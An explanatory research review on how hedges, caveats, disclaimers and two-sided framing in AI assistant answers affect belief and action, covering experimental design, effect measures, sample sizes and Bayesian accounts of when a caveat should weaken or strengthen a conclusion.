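# Do hedging and "on the other hand" framing in AI answers reduce the effect of the conclusion on belief and action?

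## What are hedges, caveats and balanced answers?

When AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer a question that calls for judgement, they often soften their conclusions with a "probably", a condition under which the conclusion would fail, a reminder that AI makes mistakes, or a passage that begins "on the other hand". This wording is meant to keep people from trusting an answer more than it deserves. But it may also leave someone who needed to hear a correct conclusion less convinced of it, or less ready to act on it. Psychologists, communication researchers and computer scientists have studied parts of this problem. Most of them worked with human speakers and writers, and only a few have experimented directly on hedged or balanced answers from an AI.

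The question matters more now because AI systems persuade well and many people consult them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved people's opinions further than championship debaters did. In early December 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief from DoNews that relays Bloomberg. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked an AI for advice, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026).

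### One question, seven answers

Questions that begin "Should I…?" show the differences between kinds of softening most clearly, and they are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations at random, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of these, and relationships and personal finance made up noticeably smaller shares.

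Suppose someone asks, "Should I repair my eight-year-old car or replace it?" The answers below all give the same reason for repairing it and differ only in the text around that reason.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain verdict | Repair it. Fixing it costs less than buying another car. |
| Hedged verdict | You should probably repair it. Fixing it costs less than buying another car. |
| Verdict with a specific caveat | Repair it, unless the frame has rusted through. Fixing it costs less than buying another car. |
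| Verdict with a general disclaimer | Repair it. Fixing it costs less than buying another car. AI can make mistakes. |
| Verdict with the opposing point rebutted | Repair it. Fixing it costs less than buying another car. A newer car would use less fuel, but the saving would take many years to cover the price. |
| Verdict with the opposing point left standing | Repair it. Fixing it costs less than buying another car. A newer car would use less fuel. |
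| Both sides, no verdict | Fixing it costs less than buying another car. A newer car would use less fuel. |

A verdict is an explicit statement of the overall conclusion, in this case "repair it". Only the last answer lacks one.

### Hedges

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the speaker's stated certainty, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) traces the idea to the linguists George Lakoff and Bruce Fraser. In 1973, Lakoff described hedges as words that make a category fuzzier or less fuzzy. Fraser described them as a way for speakers to show how far they commit themselves to a statement. Fraser's description is more useful for AI answers, because an assistant that says "you should probably repair the car" uses "probably" only to show how confident it is in the advice.

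Readers seem to turn such phrases into rough degrees of confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes sample sentences that five people each scored for confidence from 0 to 100. A sentence opening "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55, one opening "I'm positive that" averaged 90, and a statement with no marker of confidence averaged about 78. The exact figures mean little with only five readers and one sentence of each kind, but they suggest that people hear a plain verdict as fairly confident rather than certain.

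The scores also leave out how vague these expressions are, and two people can take quite different amounts of doubt from the same "probably". Terranova and colleagues asked crowdworkers for a lower and an upper bound on how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct, and in English the gap averaged about 23 percentage points. Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident expressions than speakers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least confident ones.

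A hedge's usefulness to the reader depends on calibration, which is how closely the certainty expressed matches how often the answers are right. If an assistant attaches "probably" to a set of answers and 70% of them are correct, a reader who takes "probably" to mean about 70% has an accurate idea of how reliable those answers are. Current models are imperfectly calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that a model's internal probabilities matched its accuracy better than its hedges did, and that its hedges matched it better than the confidence figures it gave when asked for a number.

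Some researchers count hedges with fixed word lists. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used one list for hedges, including "might", "perhaps" and "probably", and another for boosters, which are words such as "clearly" and "definitely" that raise stated certainty. The method is quick but captures only part of what softens an answer. In the table above, it would detect the hedged verdict but miss the caveat about rust, because "unless the frame has rusted through" contains none of the listed words.

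### Caveats and disclaimers

A caveat is a specific limit on a conclusion, such as a condition under which it fails. For example, "Repair the car unless the frame has rusted through" limits the advice to cars with sound frames, and an assistant can give it with full confidence.

Suppose that one in ten cars of this age has a ruined frame, that this is the only good reason to replace one, and that the assistant has no information about this car's frame. It could honestly answer "you should very probably repair it", or it could give the caveat. Both answers express the same amount of doubt, but only an owner who reads the caveat learns where the doubt comes from and knows to look under the car to settle it.

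A disclaimer is a general warning that does not depend on the answer. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes ChatGPT's standing request to check important facts as "independent of model responses". The same words would appear whether the answer was "repair it" or "replace it", and whether it was right or wrong. A new user might learn from them that the system makes errors, but they give no one a reason to doubt one answer more than another.

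Under the Model Spec, answers to legal, medical and financial questions should also include a short statement that the assistant is not a professional in the field, or a suggestion to consult one. These warnings count as disclaimers here because their wording varies with the topic but not with the conclusion.

### Two-sided answers

A two-sided answer gives reasons against its conclusion as well as for it. The sentence about fuel, unlike a hedge, is evidence about the decision itself. Someone who drives 30,000 miles a year may reasonably give it a lot of weight, while someone who drives to the shops on Saturdays may ignore it.

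Researchers call a two-sided message refutational if it rebuts the opposing points and non-refutational if it only mentions them. This distinction matters a good deal in studies of human persuasion. In the car example, the rebuttal shows the owner how the assistant weighed fuel against price. Without it, the owner can't tell whether the assistant had already considered fuel when it said "repair it." If it had, an owner who gives the advice less weight because of fuel is counting fuel twice.

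The answer with both sides and no verdict leaves the owner to do all the weighing. In everyday speech, people would call this answer "balanced", and they might call the previous two balanced as well. This loose usage confuses comparisons between a "balanced" answer and a plain one, because the balanced answer may include an opposing point, lack a verdict, or both. Equal space for two positions can also mislead when the evidence strongly favours one, a problem called false balance. If the repair costs £300 and a comparable car costs £9,000, one sentence for each side gives the owner a poor picture of the choice.

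AI answers often mix these elements, partly because the companies ask for it. In one Model Spec example, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. The reply that OpenAI approves declines to give direct financial advice, notes that broad index funds suit most people better than individual stocks, suggests a licensed professional and offers to set out the case for and against, but doesn't say whether to buy the shares. In another example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The approved reply mentions many possible causes, names orthostatic hypotension (a sudden drop in blood pressure) as the typical one, and advises seeing a doctor if the symptoms are frequent or severe. The Model Spec lists the bare diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension", as a violation.

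Anthropic wants Claude to speak frankly, but it too objects to some plain verdicts, such as telling someone their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them when Claude has heard only one side. In such cases, the missing information is a good reason for a softer answer. How that softening affects readers is still an open question.

### Four meanings of "impact"

"Impact" can refer to at least four things, and an answer may change one without changing the others.

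The first is belief about a fact, such as whether repairing the car will cost its owner less over the next three years. An attitude is how favourably a person views an option or a policy. The owner can accept every figure about cost and still dislike keeping an old car, just as a voter can accept an estimate of what a tax would raise and still oppose it.

Certainty is how sure people are of their own view. Two car owners may both prefer repair, one barely sure and the other certain. A hedge could plausibly make the certain owner as unsure as the other. A study that recorded only which option each owner preferred would miss that change, even though it might make the owner much easier for a car salesman to persuade the following week.

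The last of the four is action, which here means booking the garage or buying another car. It is usually what people care about, and it is the hardest to observe. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later said they had followed its advice on health, careers and relationships. These reports are closer to action than opinion ratings are, but they still rely on what people say they did. Conversation records are weaker evidence still, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

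An effect on action can't safely be inferred from effects on the other three. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, yet donations did not differ between the groups. A rating of "convincing" is an opinion about the adviser rather than the donation, so it does not measure any of the four kinds of impact, and the experiment did not vary hedging. But the result does show that people can view an AI's advice favourably without changing their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues also note earlier evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

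### When less impact is better

A weaker effect is good only when the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an AI's wrong answers and underreliance when they reject its right ones. Softer wording could reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, so finding that people followed an AI less does not show whether they were better off. For attitudes, there may be no correct answer to score against. If the owner simply enjoys driving a new car, nobody can say that the advice to repair had too little influence.

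When one option really is better, the effect of softening depends on which answers the assistant softens. As an invented example, suppose 100 people ask the car question and the assistant recommends the better option to 80 of them. If 70% of people follow whatever verdict they receive, 56 follow good advice and 6 reject bad advice, so 62 end up with the better option. If the assistant adds the same softening phrase to every answer, and the share who follow it drops to 50%, 40 people follow good advice and 10 reject bad advice, so the total falls to 50. If the assistant instead adds the phrase only to its 20 wrong answers, and the phrase deters readers just as strongly there, 56 people follow good advice and 10 reject bad advice, so 66 end up with the better option. An assistant can achieve this gain only if it hedges where it is in fact wrong.

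## How can their effect on belief and action be measured?

To measure the effect of hedging, researchers have to randomly assign people to see different versions of the same answer. Records of ordinary conversations can't isolate this effect, because assistants probably hedge more on hard questions, and people may doubt answers to those questions regardless of the wording.

### The ideal experiment

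Suppose the eight-year-old car is a real one, and the researchers know from its records whether repairing it cost less over three years than replacing it. Each participant reads a description of the car and rates, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that repair was cheaper. They then read a randomly chosen version of the AI's answer, such as the plain verdict or the hedged one, and rate the likelihood again. Finally, they choose repair or replacement and earn £2 if they picked the cheaper option. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version they read, so any difference in their second ratings and choices that is too large to be chance must come from the version.

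One more group should see no answer, because some people change a rating just from having longer to think, and only this group can show how large that effect is. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling, which kept the experience similar without touching the issue under study. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) took ratings before and after AI answers at three levels of confidence but had no such group. Its data can show that hedged answers moved people less than unhedged ones, but not what share of the answer's influence the hedge removed.

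Researchers also have to decide what people in the no-answer group may do instead. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked people medical questions and let them use any source. Those without the AI searched the internet for about 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those who saw its unhedged answers. The study therefore compared reading an AI answer with looking the answer up. That comparison is realistic, but it doesn't measure how an AI answer affects someone who has no other source.

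Asking for a first rating may also distort the results, because people may be reluctant to change a number they have just given or may guess the purpose of the study. An experiment could test for this by skipping the first rating for a random half of the participants and comparing the results. Kim and colleagues left out the first rating altogether because they had chosen questions that few people could answer unaided.

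### Turning ratings into measures

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift | a × (after − before), with a = 1 if the AI supports the statement and a = −1 if it opposes it | A move from 40 to 55 is +15 if the AI supports the statement and −15 if it opposes it |
| Belief switch | 1 if the two ratings fall on opposite sides of 50, otherwise 0 | 40 to 55 scores 1; 55 to 90 scores 0 |
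| Weight of advice | (final − initial) / (advice − initial) | 40 to 60 with advice of 80 is 20/40 = 0.5 |
| Agreement, split by correctness | Share of final answers that match the AI's, worked out separately for its right and wrong answers | 90 of 100 people accept a right answer and 60 of 100 accept a wrong one: 90% and 60% |
| Attenuation | 1 − (effect of hedged answer / effect of plain answer), with both effects taken against the no-answer group | Average shifts of 2 with no answer, 12 with a plain one and 8 with a hedged one: 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 |

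Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues defined belief shift and belief switch to capture changes that don't show up in a record of who accepted the AI's answer. For example, someone who goes from 55 to 90 has become far more convinced without changing sides. The switch measure counts every change of side, including a move from 55 to 45 after the AI has said the statement is true. Researchers who want to know how often the AI persuaded people should therefore count only switches towards its position.

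For the no-answer group, *a* should be the side the AI would have taken. For an answer that gives both sides and no verdict, *a* should be the side the plain version takes, since the aim is to measure how much of the plain version's effect is lost.

Weight of advice suits numerical estimates, such as what the repair will cost. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way to the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. A hedge that cut the weight from 48% to 32% would have about the same effect as learning that the adviser was a novice rather than an expert.

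Weight of advice also distinguishes the AI's influence from coincidental agreement. Suppose an AI advises 80 and two people both finish at 79. If one started at 20 and the other at 78, their weights of advice are 0.98 and 0.5. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) uses weight of advice alongside the distance between the final answer and the AI's for this reason.

However, the formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) points out, and it gives extreme scores when the two are close. For example, someone who goes from 79 to 82 on advice of 80 scores 3. Someone who moves away from the advice gets a negative score. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which compares how people with and without schizophrenia take advice, treats a score as well defined only if the final answer lies between the first answer and the advice.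 That rule would be bad for research on hedging because it would discard the people whom the hedged answer had pushed away from the AI's position.

A regression, which estimates a single weight from everyone's moves at once, avoids the division but gives more influence to people who started far from the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes this difference. Suppose one person moves the whole way across a gap of 10 points and another moves 9 points across a gap of 90. Their average weight of advice is 0.55, while the regression weight is about 0.11. Both figures are correct, but researchers should choose which measure to use before they see the data.

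Averages can also hide what individuals do. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*) explain that a mean of 0.3 could come from people who always move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from people who ignore it 70% of the time and adopt it completely the other 30%. The full spread of scores is worth reporting because a hedge could lower the average by making everyone slightly more cautious or by making a few people reject the answer entirely.

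Verbal hedges are harder to handle because it isn't clear what number an assistant has advised when it says a statement is "probably true". Suppose a reader takes "probably" to mean 70% and raises their own estimate from 40% to 70%. If we treat the advice as 100%, the weight is 0.5, and the hedge seems to have halved the AI's influence. If we treat it as 70%, the weight is 1, and the reader has followed the AI completely. Measuring belief shift doesn't require choosing a number, but the result is still ambiguous, since a smaller shift after a hedged answer may mean that the reader distrusted the AI or that they understood the hedge.

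The simplest measure to collect is how often people's answers agree with the AI's, since it doesn't require asking for their view beforehand. Agreement alone is weak evidence of influence, because people may reach the same answer without the AI's help. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who never saw the AI's answers still matched them 58% of the time, compared with 81% for people who read them without hedges.

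Measuring agreement separately for right and wrong AI answers shows whether lower agreement helped or did harm, which a single average would hide. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested an AI that hedged when its own estimates were uncertain, which it did on 29 wrong contributions and 13 right ones. Hedging cut acceptance of the wrong ones from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance, and acceptance of the right ones from 87% to 49%.

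Attenuation is the share of the plain answer's effect that the hedge removes, so researchers can use it to compare a loss in belief with a loss in action. In the table's example, the plain answer moves people 10 points more than no answer does and the hedged answer moves them 6 points more, so the hedge removes 40% of the effect. Without the no-answer group, a researcher would compare the total shifts of 8 and 12 points and report a loss of only a third. Attenuation is negative if the hedge strengthens the answer and exceeds 100% if the hedge moves people in the opposite direction. The ratio becomes unreliable when the plain answer has little effect. A fall from 1 point to half a point is an attenuation of 50%, but a little noise in either figure could turn it into 0 or 100%. Studies should therefore report the difference in points as well, with a margin of error for both.

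### What else changes along with the hedge

Hedged and plain versions of an answer usually differ in more than how certain they sound, most obviously in length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI's answers without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The extra length of a wordy hedge might therefore restore some of the confidence that its doubt takes away. That experiment varied length and uncertainty separately, at three levels each. A simpler remedy is to add neutral filler to the plain version until the two are equally long.

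Filler doesn't solve the problem for caveats and opposing points, because they add information. To isolate the effect of the caveat about rust, an extra group could read the same fact as background: "Rust can ruin the frame of a car this old. Repair it." If this group reacts like the group that read the caveat, the effect came from the fact itself rather than from its framing as a caveat.

Another problem is that researchers often have an AI produce the hedged version, and it may change more than the tone. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) told an AI to rewrite scientific claims more cautiously without changing their factual content. In one rewrite, "46.6%" of participants became "approximately 46.6%", which could also be true if the figure were slightly different. The team automatically filtered out rewrites that put a hedge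 just before a number or comparison, then had language-technology researchers judge a sample of the rest. Only 78% of the judgements found that the meaning was preserved, compared with about 85% when a single cautious word was inserted into an otherwise unchanged claim.

Kim and colleagues kept tighter control by changing only the opening of each answer, replacing "Yes" or "No" with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". This works for short verdicts. When the doubt has to run through a whole answer, researchers could adapt a method from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which studied how features of a text affect the scores it gets from AI systems called reward models. *RATE* found that an AI asked to change one feature of a text also tends to fix typos and adjust the length, so its method rewrites each text twice. To study hedging, an AI would turn a plain answer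 into a hedged one, then turn that hedged answer back into a plain one. Participants would see one of the two rewrites, never the original. Both versions would then include the side effects of rewriting, which should cancel out when the two are compared.

Reber and colleagues make clear that the side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions. That may not hold for hedging, because adding doubt tends to lengthen a text and removing it tends to shorten it. Researchers would still have to check the length and have people compare the facts in both versions.

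Readers can also mistake which side the AI is on. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues asked participants after each answer whether the AI had supported or opposed the statement, and participants were wrong 9.8% of the time. These mistakes affect the measurement because belief shift is positive when people move toward the AI's side and negative when they move away. People seemed to move away from the AI in 19.3% of cases, but in only 12.2% when the researchers used the side each person thought the AI had taken.

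Testing the answers on a separate set of readers beforehand would catch the confusing ones. The main analysis should include everyone in the experiment, even those who misread the answer, because dropping them could bias the comparison. If hedges cause some of the misreading, the people who remain in the hedged group will be more careful readers than those in the plain group. Misreading caused by hedges should also count as part of their effect, because a hedge that hides the conclusion weakens the answer in everyday use too.

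Showing the same person both hedged and unhedged answers can cause another distortion, by exaggerating the effect of the hedge. In one of Kim and colleagues' groups, half the answers opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". People in this group agreed with about 71% of the hedged answers and 85% of the unhedged ones, a gap of 14 points. People who saw only unhedged answers agreed with about 81%. Compared with them, the hedge lowered agreement by around 10 points. The other 4 points came from people agreeing more with unhedged answers when these were mixed with hedged ones. This split is rough, and first-person hedges produced no such boost.

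Participants who see only hedged or only unhedged answers can't compare the two. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reports that most experiments on AI persuasion show each participant only one kind of message. But real assistants hedge some answers and not others, so users normally see both. An experiment could measure the effect of this contrast directly by adding a third group that sees a mixture.

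Finally, a result may depend on which topics a study uses. Kim and colleagues used eight medical questions, four of which the AI got wrong, so one unusual question could noticeably change the results for wrong answers. One outcome that Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured was how many times people clicked a button to raise money for a campaign group. The AI's effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant once they left out a single petition, on child poverty. Recruiting more people doesn't solve this problem, because they would still be responding to the same few topics.

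The remedy is to use many topics and show every version of the answer on each. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues used 120 factual claims and 120 opinions, and their statistical model gave each statement its own baseline because people change their minds more easily about some statements than others. A fuller model would also let the effect of the hedge vary by topic. That would widen the margin of error, but the result would then apply to questions beyond those in the experiment.

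### How many people it takes

Two wordings of the same answer probably differ only slightly in their effects, so a study needs a large sample to detect the difference. Statisticians describe the size of a difference with d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. If people's belief shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, d = 0.2 is a difference of 5 points and d = 0.1 is a difference of 2.5 points.

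By convention, a study should have 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the true difference is d, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it, and if there is no difference, it has a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. With n people in each of two groups, chance alone typically moves the gap between the averages by √(2/n) standard deviations, a quantity called the standard error. The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the 5% threshold, and another 0.84 so that four studies in five get past it. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

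n ≈ 15.7 / d² people per group.

A study needs roughly 390 people per group to detect a difference of d = 0.2 and 1,570 to detect d = 0.1, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample.

An experiment can easily be large enough to show that an AI persuades people but too small to show what a hedge does. If a plain answer moves people by d = 0.4 compared with no answer, about 100 people per group are enough to detect the effect. If a hedge removes a quarter of that effect, the hedged and plain answers differ by only d = 0.1, and detecting the difference takes 1,570 people per group. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had about 1,000 people for each persuasion strategy in their second experiment, which by this formula is enough to detect a difference between two strategies of about d = 0.13. If a much smaller study finds no significant effect of hedging, that does not show that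 hedging has no effect.

The formula applies when each person gives one rating and the researchers compare simple averages. Taking first ratings into account can reduce the number of people needed, by about half if first and second ratings correlate at 0.7. Asking each person several questions also helps, but ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people. For designs like this, researchers often simulate the experiment instead of using the formula. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues took data from 57 pilot participants, added the effects they expected, and simulated datasets of 100 to 500 people. They found that 300 people would give them more than 80% power.

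Testing whether hedges act differently on right and wrong answers requires four groups: plain and right, hedged and right, plain and wrong, hedged and wrong. The researcher subtracts the effect of the hedge on right answers from its effect on wrong answers. The result contains the chance error of four averages, compared with two in a simple comparison of hedged and plain answers. Each group has to be twice as large to keep the error the same, and there are twice as many groups, so the total sample is about four times as large for an effect of the same size. At d = 0.2, the simple comparison takes about 785 people in all, and the test of right against wrong takes about 3,140.

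In practice the test may need more people. If a hedge lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 0.2 and of right answers by 0.1, the difference between the two effects is 0.1, and the total rises to about 12,600 people. Showing each person both right and wrong answers would reduce these numbers, but this test would still need a larger sample than the other.

### Measuring what people do

Asking people whether they acted on an answer is the easiest way to find out, but their reports can be very inaccurate. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they had relied on their own reading of the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but records showed that they had clicked a link on only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the links' titles. Love and colleagues cite other studies in which people's stated trust in a machine did not match how they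 used it.

Intentions are a step further from action. A researcher might ask how willing someone is to follow legal advice or buy a product. Noels and colleagues found that many studies of AI persuasion measure only intentions, and they warn that purely hypothetical intentions can be poor predictors of behavior. Hedging could make the problem worse. A person who read "you should probably repair it" may intend to book the garage but then take the "probably" as a reason to put it off, and a researcher who asked only about intentions would not detect the delay.

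Choices with real consequences are better evidence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues sent willing participants to a separate website to sign a real petition with their name and email address, and counted only those who finished. They also let people direct real money to a campaign group or to another charity. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured charitable giving when they compared an AI with a professional canvassing firm. But the stakes of such choices are low. Signing a petition takes a minute, and researchers can't ethically test higher-stakes choices by, for example, randomly giving some people vaguer answers about chest pain.

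Measuring both attitudes and actions lets researchers check how far the effects on each differ. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' first experiment, the effects of 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type on support for a petition had almost no correlation with their effects on signing it (r = 0.05). In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was also weak (r = 0.18). Both correlations rest on few data points, but the two effects also appeared in different people: attitudes shifted mainly among those who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. A hedge that reduces the change in attitude by a third might therefore reduce the effect on signing by more than a third, or not at all. An experiment that recruited only undecided people could miss much of the effect on action.

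Most researchers measure effects within minutes of the answer, while people still remember the wording. Noels and colleagues found few experiments that contacted people again, although some did so after a month or two. Researchers studying health or career advice have to wait because people need time to act, as in Luettgau and colleagues' trial. After a delay, they must again rely on self-report unless they can check receipts or records. Some people also won't reply to the follow-up. If those who regret following the advice are less likely to reply, the answer will look better than it was, and if a hedge changes who replies, the comparison between versions will also be biased. Researchers can look for this by comparing how many people from each group replied, and their first ratings.

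## Why might a caveat weaken a conclusion, or strengthen it?

A hedge may rightly weaken a conclusion because it accurately signals that the conclusion is uncertain. But people may also discount an answer because the speaker sounds hesitant, even though the answer is reliable. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a standard for how much a sensible listener should change their belief. Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief given new evidence, provides one.

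### How far a sensible listener should move

Suppose the owner of the eight-year-old car starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that it is worth repairing. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the owner is to get this advice if the car is worth repairing than if it isn't. An adviser who is right 90% of the time says "repair it" for 90% of the cars that are worth repairing and 10% of those that aren't, so the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Multiplying the owner's starting odds of 0.4/0.6 by 9 gives odds of 6, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

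Now suppose the adviser says "you should probably repair it", and the owner has learned that this adviser is right only 65% of the time when using that phrase. The ratio falls to 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and the owner's belief rises only to about 0.55. The hedged verdict adds 15 percentage points, about two-thirds less than the 46 the plain verdict would have added. The whole reduction is correct, because an owner who reached 0.86 after such a hedge would be too sure.

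The effect on the owner's decision could be larger or smaller than that. If owners choose whichever option seems more likely to be better, this one repairs the car after either answer, because 0.86 and 0.55 are both above 0.5. An owner who started at 30% would reach 0.79 after the plain verdict and 0.44 after the hedged one, so the hedge would change their choice from repairing the car to replacing it.

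If an adviser says "probably" with every answer and is still right 90% of the time, the word carries no information. An owner who has learned this should ignore it and raise their confidence in the advice to 0.86. A newcomer who takes "probably" to mean 65% will raise theirs only to 0.55, which gives good advice too little weight. Experience can correct this mistake only if people find out how the advice turned out, and someone who repairs a car rarely learns what replacing it would have cost.

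Hedging some answers can also strengthen the ones without a hedge. An adviser who is right 80% of the time overall might sense which answers are weak and hedge on those. Suppose these are 40% of the answers, and the adviser is right on 65% of them and on 90% of the rest. Without any hedges, the owner would have to treat every answer as 80% reliable and would reach a probability of 0.73. With them, the owner reaches 0.86 after a plain answer and 0.55 after a hedged one. This could be why people in Kim and colleagues' experiment agreed more with plain answers when these were mixed with impersonally hedged ones.

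### Opposing points and silence

The same arithmetic applies to arguments. Suppose the case for repair has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning that an owner would hear a case this strong four times as often when the car is worth repairing as when it isn't. That case alone raises the owner's belief that the car is worth repairing from 0.40 to about 0.73. If the adviser adds a point against repair with a ratio of 1/2, the odds halve and the belief ends at about 0.57, assuming the two points are separate pieces of evidence. The opposing point removes about half of the effect, and again the owner is right to change their belief less.

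An owner who already knew the opposing point should not move back at all, because the starting figure of 40% already includes it. When the adviser mentions that a newer car would use less fuel, this owner learns only that the adviser has considered fuel, which may be a reason to give the verdict more weight.

When an answer contains no opposing points, the owner's conclusion should depend on whether the adviser would have mentioned any. Suppose a serious objection exists for 40% of cars that are worth repairing and 80% of those that aren't, which gives the ratio of 1/2 used above. The absence of an objection then has a ratio of 60/20 = 3. If the adviser always mentions objections, the owner can infer that there are none, and the probability that the car is worth repairing should rise to 0.89. If the adviser never mentions them, as a garage that wants the work might not, their absence from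 the answer is uninformative and the probability should stay at the 0.73 reached from the case for repair. If the adviser would have said that there were no objections had that been true, saying nothing suggests that there is one, and the probability should fall to 0.57.

A listener who hears only one side therefore has reason to suspect an omission, unless the speaker has a record of giving both. An adviser with such a record has less influence when there are objections to disclose, but more when there are none. In this example the two effects cancel out exactly, so across all the cars for which the adviser makes the same case for repair, the owners' average belief is 0.73 whether the adviser discloses objections or hides them. But disclosure makes owners more confident about the cars that are more likely to be worth repairing. Experiments on two-sided messages can test whether real audiences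 respond to candour in this way.

A specific caveat can strengthen a conclusion more directly, because the owner can check it. If the 90%-reliable adviser is wrong to recommend repair only when the frame is rusted, an owner who is warned about rust, looks underneath and finds sound metal can be almost certain that repair is right. The adviser's recommendation alone could not justify that much confidence.

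### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Few people know how often an assistant is right about car repairs, so they have to judge its reliability from what they can observe, including how sure it sounds. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, described a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three. In the second and third, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought they were, and in the third it also affected how many correct calls the students believed they had made.

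These students mistakenly inferred a better record from confidence, whereas the Bayesian owner discounts a hedge because the adviser's record justifies it. Their shortcut can still be reasonable. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) breaks it into two claims, that knowing the right answer makes people confident and that listeners find confident people more persuasive. Where the first claim holds, following the confident speaker is a good policy. With an AI, whether it holds depends on calibration, and if a system sounds sure of everything, its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right.

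Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, measured how reflective people were with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. Less reflective people took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that the matter was close to certain. The pattern appeared both when people judged a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters.

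Palmeira and Heath also studied advisers who made several predictions. Those whose confidence varied from one prediction to the next seemed more expert, and an adviser could gain by lowering average confidence while varying it more. The Bayesian owner should treat an adviser who hedges selectively in much the same way. But listeners in these experiments rewarded variation itself, which an adviser could also produce by varying the wording at random. Variation is a fair sign of expertise only if the confident predictions come true more often.

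### Which hedges cost influence

Research on hedges in speech grew out of studies of courtroom testimony. *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, by Oba and Berger, reports that the anthropologist William O'Barr examined more than 150 hours of testimony and found that defendants and ordinary witnesses used more hedges, hesitations and filler words than judges and expert witnesses did. Later researchers called this style "powerless language", and a 1998 meta-analysis by Burrell and Koper found that it tends to make speakers less persuasive. But most of the experiments changed several features at once, so a message with "maybe" might also have had "uh" and "you know". The experiments are therefore poor evidence about AI assistants, which hedge without hesitations or filler words.

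Studies that tested hedges on their own have produced conflicting results. In 2005, Blankenship and Holtgraves found that a message containing six different hedges was less persuasive than one with none, but Hosman and Siltanen found no effect in 2011. Oba and Berger think the results conflict because researchers treated all hedges as interchangeable. For instance, in 2008 Durik and colleagues compared an unhedged argument with one that contained both "probably" and "possibly", although "probably" implies a much higher likelihood than "possibly".

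Oba and Berger tested the idea with a small but real choice between two travel articles to read. The first would take longer for the same pay, and participants saw a comment on it from a supposed earlier reader. When the comment was "This will be a great article" or "I believe this will be a great article", 63% chose the longer article, but only 20% did when it was "I guess this will be a great article". In a second experiment, the plain comment persuaded 68% of participants, compared with 63% for "Looks to me like" and 44% for "Looks like".

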